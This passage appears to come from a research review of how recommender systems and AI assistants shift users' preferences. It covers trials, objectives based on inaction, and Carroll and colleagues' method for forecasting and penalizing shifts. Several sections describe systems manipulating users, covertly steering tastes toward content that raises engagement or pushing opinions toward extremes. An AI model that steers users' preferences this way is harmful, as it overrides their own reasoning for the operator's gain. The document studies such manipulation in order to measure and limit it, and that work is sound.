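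Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues. They could choose both. Across all three groups, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent.

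The differences between groups are more informative than the overall change, which could partly reflect news about AI or familiarity with the survey. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the group with personal topics and by 9.5 points in the group that chose its own topics, but fell by 1.2 points in the group with non-personal topics. This is good evidence that what people discussed with ChatGPT affected whom they said they wanted to talk to.

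The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis covered only 981, mainly because participants missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked discussing personal matters with ChatGPT were more likely to drop out of the personal group, the shift would look larger than it was. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't compare users with non-users, and it didn't end with a period in which participants stopped using ChatGPT. It also relied on participants' own answers and didn't track whom they turned to.

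Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. Causation could run the other way, since people who like confiding in an AI may invite more validation. The researchers randomized the topic but not the chatbot's behavior, so the trial does not show whether training the assistant to validate less would reduce the shift. It also does not show that ChatGPT had learned to cause the shift because doing so increased use.

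### Feed experiments and the dispute over null results

The largest experiments on personalized systems have changed social media feeds. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes two from 2023. Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users less content from politically like-minded sources, and Guess and colleagues showed people less reshared content. Surveys showed no resulting reduction in polarized opinions in either experiment.

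These results give some support to the view that the worry about preference change is overstated. The experiments altered real users' feeds, and the attitudes that critics expected to change did not. Null results for personalized chatbots also support this view, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers should use such findings to adjust their assumptions about the effects of personalization.

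*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) questions how much the feed experiments can show. The standard analysis assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on which version of the system other people use. On a social network it does, because the posts participants saw depended largely on what other users wrote and shared, and most of those users still had the ordinary algorithm. The paper contrasts the feed experiments with one on X, in which independent researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. The X experiment had stronger effects on how participants felt about the opposing party, perhaps because it changed the content directly.

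*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) adds evidence that ranking can affect attitudes. In a large field experiment, it tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, four of them designed to reduce polarization. Of ten main outcomes specified in advance, three showed statistically significant effects: polarization, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there. The other seven, which included mental health and political knowledge, did not.

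Timing could also explain some null results, because an experiment that removes an algorithm after years of use may come too late to reverse its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. Switching users from a chronological feed to the platform's own ranking moved their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching users the other way had no comparable effect. If the researchers had tested only the removal of the algorithm, they would have missed this effect and might have concluded that the algorithm had no influence. Neither switch changed users' partisanship or their feelings toward the opposing side.

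The experiment also shows that seven weeks can be long enough for some opinions to move. Critics who call a null trial too short should therefore say how long a trial would have to be and how large a shift they expect, because otherwise no result could count against their view. Those who cite null results should say which shifts the trial was large enough to rule out. A trial that finds no change in political attitudes is also weak evidence that a video feed hasn't changed someone's taste for long films.

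The effect on X lasted partly because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. The algorithm's influence could therefore continue through these follows even if users' underlying preferences had not changed. To test this, researchers could restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of users when they switch off the algorithm. If the opinions persisted in both halves, the change would more likely be in the users themselves.

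A memory profile could have the same effect in a trial of an assistant. If the developer turns off personalization for a month and then restores each user's old profile, the assistant may resume its earlier suggestions and produce a shift that appears to have lasted. The survey team should take its final measurement before anyone gets a profile back, and the developer should give a random half of users a copy of their profile from before the trial.

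## Choosing which of a user's preferences to judge the system by

A trial like the one in the last section can show that an assistant made its users keener on staying at home, but not whether it served them well, because an evening at home may be what they want now and the opposite of what they wanted when they signed up. To judge the assistant, evaluators first have to choose the reference preferences, meaning the preferences that the assistant ought to satisfy.

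An evaluator could judge the system by the preferences the user had at the start, has now, would have now without the system's influence, or would have if better informed. The evaluator could also go by the user's wishes about how their preferences should change.

Suppose a news site personalizes its feed for a reader. When she joined, she gave investigative reporting a weight of 70 percent and celebrity news 30 percent. Her weights are now 20 and 80, and the site estimates that they would be 60 and 40 without personalization. To score a feed, we multiply the share of each kind of story by the weight she gives it and add the results. By her initial preferences, a feed with 10 percent investigative and 90 percent celebrity stories scores 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.34.

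| Feed (investigative/celebrity) | By initial preferences (70/30) | By current preferences (20/80) | By projected preferences (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90/10 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The celebrity-heavy feed is the best of the three by her current preferences and the worst by the other two standards. The even feed's score of 0.5 is no evidence that it suits her. It contains half of each kind and the weights add up to one, so it would score 0.5 for any reader.

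The site gained from the change in her tastes. The best of these feeds scored 0.66 by her preferences when she joined, and the best one now scores 0.74 by her current preferences. Judging the site by her initial preferences would remove that gain, but it would also hold her to tastes she might have outgrown anyway. The projection tries to allow for changes that would have happened without the site while leaving out those the site caused.

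### How to build a projection

Nobody can observe the 60/40 reader, so the site has to construct her by estimating the natural preference shift, which is how the user's preferences would have changed without the site's steering.

A user's natural preferences are easy to define in a worked example. In their 2024 work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The preferences the user then develops are the natural ones, and any system that changes the probabilities of that course of events counts as influencing the user. This works because the designer of the example decides what doing nothing means and how the user responds to it.

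For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues (2022) start from an ideal user who could look through all existing content and choose freely. Since no such user exists, they substitute one who receives random recommendations. In their simulation, the random recommender also changed users' tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the recommenders trained for engagement. The preferences predicted under random recommendations are therefore not the same as the ones the user started with.

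Random selection removes the steering but not the influence of the catalog. If nine in ten of the site's stories are about celebrities, a random feed is the 10/90 feed. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning behind the method promising but its execution inadequate. Their objection, that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, applies to any projection.

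A comparison group replaces the imagined user with real people, such as the waiting group in the last section's trial. *Constructive Alignment* cites another example, a randomized study before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. But a comparison group yields an average. Suppose half the readers have weights of 90/10 and the other half 30/70. Their average is 60/40, which gives the celebrity-heavy feed a score of 0.42, as in the table. The feed actually scores 0.18 for the first half and 0.66 for the second, so the projection is wrong for every reader in the group.

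### Objectives built on doing nothing

A developer with a projection could train a system to satisfy it. Carroll and colleagues examine this in the 2024 paper under the name of natural-shift reward. At each step *t*, the system earns

Σ P(θ at step *t* | inaction) × R(θ, action)

where θ is one possible set of preferences, R is the score that someone with those preferences would give the action, and the sum runs over all the possible sets. In words, the system earns the average score that its action would get from the people this user might have become without it.

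For the news reader, the best feed by this objective contains only investigative stories. It scores 0.6 by the projection and 0.2 by her actual preferences. The objective can also push people into lives they dislike. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he never pursues it and keeps the ambition. Because the poet's life scores highly by his natural preferences, the objective favors urging him into it. But once he is a poet he hates it, and by his own later judgment he loses 10 points at every step.

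Clickbait is another example of this weakness. A user who never saw clickbait would never have learned to distrust it, so it always looks attractive when judged by natural preferences. The best policy under the objective therefore keeps showing clickbait to users even after they are thoroughly disillusioned with it.

The constrained objective allows only policies under which the user's preferences develop with exactly the same probabilities as they would if the system did nothing. Among these, the best policy is the one that best satisfies the user's preferences at each moment. Under this objective, the system could not influence the poet's preferences. But almost anything a system does makes some difference to what people want later, so hardly any policy meets the condition, and in most of the paper's examples only inaction does.

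Under both objectives, the system forgoes helping people change for the better. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a unanimity rule, which they call ParetoUD. It admits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the user could reach under any policy. Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one for which no other passing policy is better for some version of the user and worse for none. An advantage of the rule is that it never has to add up or compare ratings from different versions of a person, which nobody knows how to put on one scale.

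This approach works well when the different versions of the user agree. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chooses, the future Taylor will prefer it to the other, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career.

The rule also resembles a test from the debate over nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. According to the 2024 paper, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterward. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and proposes that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The news reader's feed would pass Paul and Sunstein's test, since she now likes it, but fail Pettigrew's.

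Requiring every version of a person to agree can prevent a system from acting when those versions disagree. The reader with 70/30 weights wants more investigative stories than the site's default feed contains, and the reader with 20/80 weights wants fewer. No change in the mix satisfies both, so only the default passes, whatever it is. The site could still remove duplicates or false stories if every version of her preferred that. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend inaction in realistic cases. Carroll and colleagues concede this, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, the designers should reconsider building the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that converts people to conspiracy theories, but it is hard to accept for a news feed that readers sought out.

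The rule isn't always cautious enough, either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and because he always drinks one less than he aims for, he drinks two. The unanimity rule permits this because every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one. His added worry doesn't count against the policy, because each version compares the two amounts with its own level of worry already fixed. Yet Charlie's own rating at the time falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess. The example is artificial, as they admit, but it is easy to imagine a user who is doing what he always wanted to do but is anxious.

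### What inaction means for an assistant in daily use

Only the default feed passes in the news example, so whoever defines the default decides the result. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranked stories by readers' votes would show it. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A list of the newest stories or an editor's selection would have been just as defensible.

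A chat assistant has no obvious default. When someone asks whether to take a job in another city, silence is one option, but without the assistant they might have asked a friend, searched the web or opened a different chatbot. A developer can compare the assistant with no assistant, with the same assistant minus its memory, or with the same model giving everybody the same answer. As in the last section's trial, only the comparison with no assistant detects an influence that reaches every user, but the measured difference also includes the effects of everything useful that people learned from the assistant.

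This gets harder over time. After two years of daily use, the user may have different friends and a different job than they would have had without the assistant, so estimating what they would have wanted without it becomes mostly guesswork. If the assistant suddenly goes silent, that also affects the user, since someone who has come to rely on it will feel the loss.

*Constructive Alignment* suggests choosing the baseline to fit the setting. For a tutoring system, the right comparison may be a human tutor, who also changes what students care about. The paper adds that a baseline of no intervention fails where a person's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. The constrained objective would not penalize an assistant for leaving a gambler's desire to gamble unchanged.

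So a developer who claims "no influence" should say which alternative the system is being compared with, and choose the one that users would most likely have turned to. Carroll and colleagues add that more caution about influence is needed where nobody can define inaction, because there is less to check the system against.

### Why a natural preference has no special authority

Even if the 60/40 projection is perfectly accurate, it is fair to ask why it should count for more than what the reader actually wants. Without the personalized feed, her tastes would have depended on her friends, advertising, and that year's scandals. *Constructive Alignment* draws on a large body of research in which tools, media, social networks and institutions all help form what people want. Schools and public health campaigns do so on purpose. If a rival publisher's advertisements would have moved her from 70/30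 to 60/40, then the projection includes their effect, and treating it as her true taste would give the rival an authority that the news site doesn't have.

This reply seems right, but we can also use the projection to measure the site's effect on the reader. She is 40 points away from where she would have been, and the site is responsible for that difference in a way that it isn't responsible for her friends' influence, particularly since it profited. That is a good reason to look into how the change came about, but not a reason to reverse it.

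### Preferences the user would have if better informed

Another way to avoid relying on preferences the user has by accident is to ask what the user would want with full information. The 2024 paper traces this idea to the philosopher Roderick Firth, who described an ideal observer in 1952, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

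No one can question a fully informed person to find out what a user would want. Firth's observer, for example, would have to know everything. A developer might try to infer informed preferences from the behavior of ordinary, badly informed people, but that requires separating what they want from their mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that this can't be done in general. They expect developers to keep using preferences that are mixed up with moods, false beliefs and habits.

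A more modest version is workable. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should at least not add to the factual errors on which a user's preferences depend. It reports that in earlier work by the same researchers, students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and changed when the researchers corrected those theories. If the news site's feed has left the reader with the impression that investigative reporters no longer cover her city, the site can show her that they do and see whether her weights change. If the weights change, part of her shift to 20/80 came from that mistake. The method doesn't help with preferences that don't depend on factual beliefs, and *Constructive Alignment* limits it to factual error so that nobody uses it to settle moral disagreements.

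### How the preference came about

All of these standards use a person's preferences without considering how the person came to have them. Two examples in the 2024 paper show why this matters. In one, the system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her again whenever she is tired.

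The two cases are mathematically identical. In each, the person could have either of two sets of preferences, what they want under one set rates badly under the other, and the system can move them between the two. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least consider nudging Diana. No objective that uses only the scores can treat the two cases differently. Distinguishing them requires some further fact, and an obvious candidate is how the new preference arose.

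According to historical accounts of autonomy, whether a desire is a person's own depends on its past. In his 1991 article "Autonomy and Personal History," John Christman proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to the process that produced it and did not resist it, or would not have resisted it had they paid attention. They must also be able to reflect on that process without self-deception or influences that block reflection.

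Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives the best-known argument that whether a preference is a person's own depends on how they acquired it. Ann is an exceptionally devoted philosopher who values her work above almost everything. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after careful thought, has given other things more importance. The dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Afterward Beth works as hard as Ann, is as content, and approves of her own values as fully. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her mental life. If he is right, a person's current satisfaction with a preference, however great, can't show that it is their own. Others, including Harry Frankfurt, have held that what matters is whether people identify with their desires, however they acquired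 them.

To apply Christman's test, the news site would show the reader the dated record of her tastes, the celebrity stories it promoted and why it promoted them, then ask whether she would have objected at the time. She might say that she had a hard year and was glad of something light, or that she never noticed and is annoyed. The test also answers the reply about peers and advertisers, because it applies to them in the same way and needs no natural baseline.

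This test's weakness is that the site has already changed the person answering. People also seldom know where their tastes came from, and many would be embarrassed by the origin of harmless ones, such as a love of a song from a commercial. Applied strictly, the test could rule out much of what people enjoy.

### Four marks of manipulation

An investigator can look at the influence itself instead of asking the user. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues reviews definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper doesn't settle on one definition, because each of the four has problems. The first section covered incentives and intent. An incentive isn't enough by itself, and it isn't strictly necessary either, because a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance.

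Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, where people generally know someone is trying to change their mind and can resist. Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Ashton and Franklin side with those who think a person can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. Covertness is also awkward to measure. One proxy is how well users understand the system, and by that measure almost any large recommender is covert.

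The 2023 paper defines an action as harming someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition again requires choosing which preferences to judge by. If the alternative to the 10/90 feed was an even one, which scores 0.5 either way, then the site harmed the reader by her projected preferences, which give the 10/90 feed 0.42, and benefited her by her current preferences, which give it 0.74. The paper rejects her initial state as the point of comparison, since people change without anyone manipulating them, and a news service that keeps someone informed is supposed to change their beliefs. Manipulation also doesn't always do harm. When a government makes organ donation the default, many more people register, largely because changing a default takes effort. Some would call that a beneficial manipulation, and others would say that it harms people by bypassing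 their reasoning.

The four marks are most useful as questions for an investigation. The site had an incentive to change the news reader's tastes, since her new ones score higher. It probably hid the process from her, if only by never mentioning it. Evidence of intent would have to come from the system's behavior, such as showing her stories that reduced its clicks at first, as the polarizing recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans did.

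### What users want to want

Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because the same recommendation can cause the same shift in two people and only one of them may be glad of it. The two people differ in their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Click data alone can't distinguish a film someone is happy to enjoy from one they wish they didn't enjoy.

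They distinguish this from wanting one's preferences to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Many people with guilty pleasures don't want to lose them. A system can therefore fail people either by changing their tastes in ways they don't want or by keeping them stuck with tastes they would like to change. The constrained objective would count the second failure as a success.

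People also care about what changes their preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these concerns "preference-change preferences" in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and use them to help separate permissible change from manipulation. The news reader might be happy for a friend's enthusiasm to draw her toward celebrity news, but unhappy for a ranking algorithm to do it.

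Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them say whether the inference is right. The system could then treat a wrong inference as an anomaly. Their short position paper includes no experiment. Users would also quickly tire of such questions if they came with every recommendation.

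Chen and colleagues found that what people say they value in an assistant's replies predicts their ratings poorly. A guilty pleasure produces this pattern, because the person sincerely wants one thing but gives high ratings to another. The mismatch is a reason to collect both stated values and ratings.

Ashton and Franklin raise the serious objection themselves, which is that a system required to respect meta-preferences could change those first, and then change everything else with the user's approval. This is what happened to Beth, whose brainwashers replaced the values she would have used to judge what they did. Ashton and Franklin say nobody knows how easy it would be for a system to change meta-preferences. They rely partly on the claim that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing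 their wish to be healthy, although a serious illness can change even that.

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework can't express these wishes directly, because it scores what the system does and not the change from one set of preferences to another, a limitation they acknowledge. *Constructive Alignment* uses meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it pursues the user's well-being. One limit requires that users endorse the outcome when they look back on it, but a system could meet this requirement by changing users so that they endorse it. The paper therefore also caps how far and how fast the system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline.

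A site can make the loophole harder to use by asking readers what they want when they join. If the reader said then that she hoped to follow more investigative reporting, the feed could not have influenced her answer. If she later says she is happy with celebrity news, that doesn't cancel the earlier answer, though she may have good reasons for the change. As in the last section's trial, the site can show her both answers and ask the same questions of people who have never used it.

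## Predicting and penalizing shifts before deployment

Once a developer has chosen reference preferences, the next step is to estimate how far a planned system would shift users away from them. A trial can measure this only after people have used the system. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose predicting the shift from the company's existing records, then training the system to limit it.

### Forecasting from logs

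The developer begins with logs of what the platform showed each user and what the user picked. The logs should come from several policies that behaved differently. If a news site has only promoted celebrity stories, its logs contain no evidence of how readers change after a month of investigative reporting, so a forecast for such a feed would be guesswork.

Logs contain choices, but the forecast concerns preferences. To get from one to the other, the developer assumes a choice model, a rule that links what users want to what they pick. Carroll and colleagues multiply an item's list of numbers *x* by the user's list *u*, as the first section described, and write the resulting value as x·u. They then use a standard rule from economics, the conditional logit, which in their version is

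P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) × exp(β × x·u)

where β sets how consistently the user picks the more valuable item. Suppose two equally common items are worth 0.9 and 0.5 to a user. With β at 1, the user picks the better one 60 percent of the time, and with β at 4, 83 percent.

Next, the developer trains a neural network on the logs. The network uses a user's history to estimate the probabilities of what the user will want at the next step. The choice model converts these probabilities into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next feed. Training adjusts the network to bring these predictions closer to the actual picks, so nobody has to label what users wanted. Since the network predicts each step from the steps before it, it also learns how preferences change in response to a feed.

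To forecast the effect of a new policy, the developer has it choose a feed for a simulated user, samples the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs shows where users' preferences would probably go. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts this approach with studies that take their rules for how preferences change from existing theories, such as the idea that people absorb mainly what fits their current beliefs. Carroll and colleagues' method learns those rules from data, so the choice model is the only part of the user's psychology that the developer specifies by hand.

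The current system may already have changed its users' preferences, and a forecast that starts from today's preferences would miss that change. The researchers therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network predicts how those initial preferences would have developed under a different policy.

### From a forecast to a penalty

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a harmful shift. They choose some courses of preference change that they are fairly willing to trust, call them safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift, which they describe as very crude, is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the natural preference shift, which they estimate with a random recommender, as the last section described. They measure the distance between the preferences a policy induces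 and the safe ones as

D = Σ E[x·u(induced) − x·u(safe)]

where the sum runs over the steps, E is the average over possible outcomes, and x is the item the user picks at each step. An item worth 0.9 under the induced preferences and 0.5 under the reference ones adds 0.4 to the distance.

Unlike an ordinary distance, this one can be negative. An item worth 0.5 under the induced preferences and 0.9 under the reference ones subtracts 0.4, which cancels out an item that adds 0.4. The formula also covers only the items that users pick. If a system shows only cooking videos and a user loses all interest in cycling, the distance can stay at zero.

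The developer then subtracts the distances from the engagement the system is trained to maximize:

Σ E[x·u(induced)] − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(natural)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the price of moving away from each reference. Substituting the formula for D and regrouping gives an objective that is easier to interpret:

Σ E[x·u(induced) + w₁ × x·u(initial) + w₂ × x·u(natural)]

The system now earns reward from three versions of the user: the present one, the one who signed up, and the one who would have seen random recommendations. Each w is the matching ν divided by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, so weighting the three versions equally means setting both penalties to one third. The regrouping works only if the penalties sum to less than 1. Above that, the system would gain by showing people things they currently dislike. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance to the reward, but the objective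 subtracts it, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

### Results when the rules of change are known

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they could know users' true preferences only in a simulation. They represented items and preferences as directions on a circle. An item was worth 1 to a user if it pointed the same way as their preferences, 0 if it was at a right angle to them, and −1 if it pointed the opposite way. Users began with preferences around 130 degrees. They chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and most predictably near 270, so a system could get more engagement from users with preferences near either of those angles.

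The users' preferences changed by a rule adapted from economics. At each step, users tended to adopt preferences that they expected future feeds to satisfy, while still giving weight to their current ones. They expected future feeds to exaggerate the mix of content in the current feed. If 60 percent of a feed was of one kind and 40 percent of another, they would expect a split of about 77 to 23. A system could therefore make users want a kind of content by filling their feeds with it.

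The logs contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each. The researchers trained their networks on 7,500 and checked them on the rest. They also trained recommenders with and without the penalty, some myopic and some with a discount factor of 0.99, weighting the three versions of the user equally. To separate the penalty's merits from forecast errors, they first trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the true rules of preference change.

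| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without the penalty got the most engagement and drove users toward one region of the circle. Unsurprisingly, it scored close to zero by users' initial preferences, since an item at 270 degrees is worth −0.77 to a user at 130 degrees. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both references, and the summed score rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

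The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30 percent, to below that of the myopic system without a penalty. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The penalty raised the myopic system's engagement, which suggests that increasing engagement and limiting preference shifts don't always conflict. However, the researchers describe that system's behavior as somewhat arbitrary because it pursued the penalized objective one step at a time.

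### Results when the rules have to be learned

A real developer doesn't know the true rules by which preferences change, so they would train and score the recommender on the learned model. The researchers tested long-horizon systems trained this way. Under the true rules, the penalized system had a summed score of 15.52, nearly as high as before, and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The penalty lowered engagement by 14 percent, from 6.40 to 5.48.

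The learned model was less reliable for evaluating the systems. It estimated the unpenalized system's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure, though its estimate of 15.15 for the penalized system was close. It also estimated that the unpenalized system's items had a total value of 1.48 by users' natural preferences. The true value was −1.83, so the model failed to show that users left to themselves would, on balance, have disliked the items.

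The model also underestimated how far users' preferences moved under the unpenalized system from the earlier test, which had trained directly on the simulated users. The reported scores imply a true distance of 8.58 from natural preferences and an estimated distance of 3.53, about 40 percent as large. This is probably because the system took users into situations that were rare in the logs. The error is dangerous because it makes the most manipulative system look safer than it is.

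As Carroll and colleagues emphasize, the estimates still ranked penalized systems above unpenalized ones, and the gaps were wide. But the model reversed the order of the two penalized systems. Their true scores were 16.05 and 15.52, while the model estimated 14.87 and 15.15, respectively. A developer could use such a forecast to reject a very manipulative system but not to choose between two similar ones.

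The logs also made forecasting easier than it might be in practice. Half of the trajectories came from a policy that showed an even mix of content 80 percent of the time, much like the random recommender used to define natural shifts. A company whose logs come only from systems built for engagement would have much less evidence of how its users' preferences change without steering.

### What the method takes for granted

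The forecast can only be as good as the choice model. If a user picks the better of two equally common items 83 percent of the time, the difference in value could be 0.4 with β at 4, or 1.6 with β at 1. If preferences can vary in strength, clicks alone can't distinguish these cases, but the estimated distance would differ by a factor of four. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can explain the same choices, though this caused no trouble in their simulation. Their network still predicted well when given a somewhat inaccurate choice model, but its predictions worsened as the error grew. A badly wrong choice model also predicts clicks poorly, which a developer can observe.

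A model that predicts clicks well may still infer the wrong preferences, and there is no record of people's true preferences to compare them with. Public data don't help much. MovieLens is a film-rating dataset that researchers often use to test recommenders. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) points out that its users typically enter all their ratings within a day, from memories of films they have already seen, so the ratings contain no preference change to learn from. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) used real interaction data, including records about books, and found that its model's representation of a user changed along with the categories the user chose. This compares two descriptions of behavior and does not show what caused the change.

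Asking users directly is a partial check on the forecast. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. A developer could also keep such answers out of training and compare them with the forecast.

The experiment used the same measure for training and for judging success. The summed score of 16.05 is the penalized objective with equal weights, so a system trained to maximize it should beat one that wasn't. Better evidence comes from the two unpenalized systems, neither of which trained on the score. The long-horizon one scored lower, and the judgment that its influence was worse came from plots of how users' preferences shifted. An independent test would use a measure outside the objective, such as whether users endorse the change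 when shown their earlier preferences.

The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. They say that not every real setting will have this property, so the experiment doesn't show how often a penalty is needed.

Developers could misuse a model that predicts how feeds change people, because it can also help a system change them. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) compares two recommenders, only one of which uses a model of opinion change to plan. In one simulated network, a user with a fixed extreme opinion had no social influence on the others, and the system had to send everyone the same recommendation. Both recommenders moved the other users toward the extreme opinion, since one item could then please everybody. The recommender with the model got more engagement and shifted opinions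 further. A company that builds a forecasting model for safety should therefore keep it away from the team trying to raise engagement.

A forecast that assumes a fixed policy does not account for what the policy learns after launch. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a moderation campaign meant to promote social good made the platform more engaging, because the recommender learned from the behavior the campaign prompted. A developer who plans to retrain a system should simulate the retraining too and repeat the forecast for each new version.

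### How the penalty can hold people back

The penalty risks reward lock-in, which means holding users to old preferences because the system is still scored on them. The experiment showed a sign of this. The items users picked from the penalized long-horizon system were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by the preferences they had at the time.

Carroll and colleagues warn that optimizing only for closeness to initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people as they are. Adding the natural reference reduces that danger, but only for changes the model can predict. Suppose a user has a baby and starts looking for advice on sleep. If the projection is based on what she clicked in her first months on the platform, it may not include an interest in babies, and the system is penalized for giving her the advice she now needs.

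Simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggest how this could affect an assistant that keeps its own record of a user's values. At each step, the record moves a fraction of the way toward the user's current values, while the assistant's influence pulls the user back toward the record. If the user's values move by 0.01 per step and the record closes a tenth of the gap each time, the record settles 0.1 behind. If it closes only a hundredth, it settles 1.0 behind, so the pull is ten times as strong. The paper, from Google DeepMind, warns that the user may keep trusting such an assistant because the two still agree, even as both fall behind a changing society.

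Updating the record faster only partly solves the problem, because the record would then also include shifts that the assistant caused. As with a memory profile, it is safer to record changes that the user raises unprompted, such as the parent's search for sleep advice.

### Setting the weights

Equal weights have no special justification, and they can be too weak to prevent a shift. Suppose a system can serve a user's existing taste with items worth 0.6 by every standard, or shift the user to a taste that values an item at 0.9, while both references value it at only 0.5. With equal weights, each step after the shift scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.9, compared with 1.8 for leaving the user alone. The system will still shift the user if the horizon is long enough for these gains to exceed the losses during the shift. To prevent this, the designer would have to weight each reference at more than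 1.5 times present engagement.

The right penalty weights therefore depend on how much the platform stands to gain from a shift, which differs between users and changes whenever the catalog does. A developer can instead set a limit on acceptable shift, train systems with a range of weights, and keep the one with the most engagement among those within the limit. People whose bonuses depend on engagement should not set the limit.

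The limit also needs a margin for error. If the forecast distance is only 40 percent of the true distance, as it was for the most manipulative system in the experiment, a developer who wants a true distance of at most 4 should set the limit at 1.6. The 40 percent figure comes from one simulation, so a company would have to find its own figure by comparing forecasts with field trials.

The penalty for shifting a preference can vary with the kind of preference. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes treating personalization as a constrained change to an assistant's objective, with few restrictions for matters such as tone and length and much tighter ones for health, politics, religion and signs of vulnerability. The paper offers only the principle, not specific weights. In the penalized objective, it could mean a weight near zero when users come to want shorter answers and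 a heavy one when they come to want more political outrage.

The balance between the two references should also change over time. In a user's first weeks, their initial preferences are recent and the projection adds little. After two years, the initial preferences mostly reflect what the user used to want, and a developer could gradually reduce their weight to avoid reward lock-in.

### Limiting the size and speed of a shift

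A system penalized for influencing its users' preferences will still influence them whenever the gain is large enough. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limits that no gain in engagement can override. It defines the gap at each step as the distance between the user's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. The system may be deployed only if the gaps total at most a budget B and no single gap exceeds a cap.

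Suppose the gap is the difference in the weight a reader gives to celebrity news, measured weekly for eight weeks. Three possible courses for the gap show which changes exceed the limits.

| Course of the gap | Sum of the weekly gaps | Largest gap | Largest change in one week |
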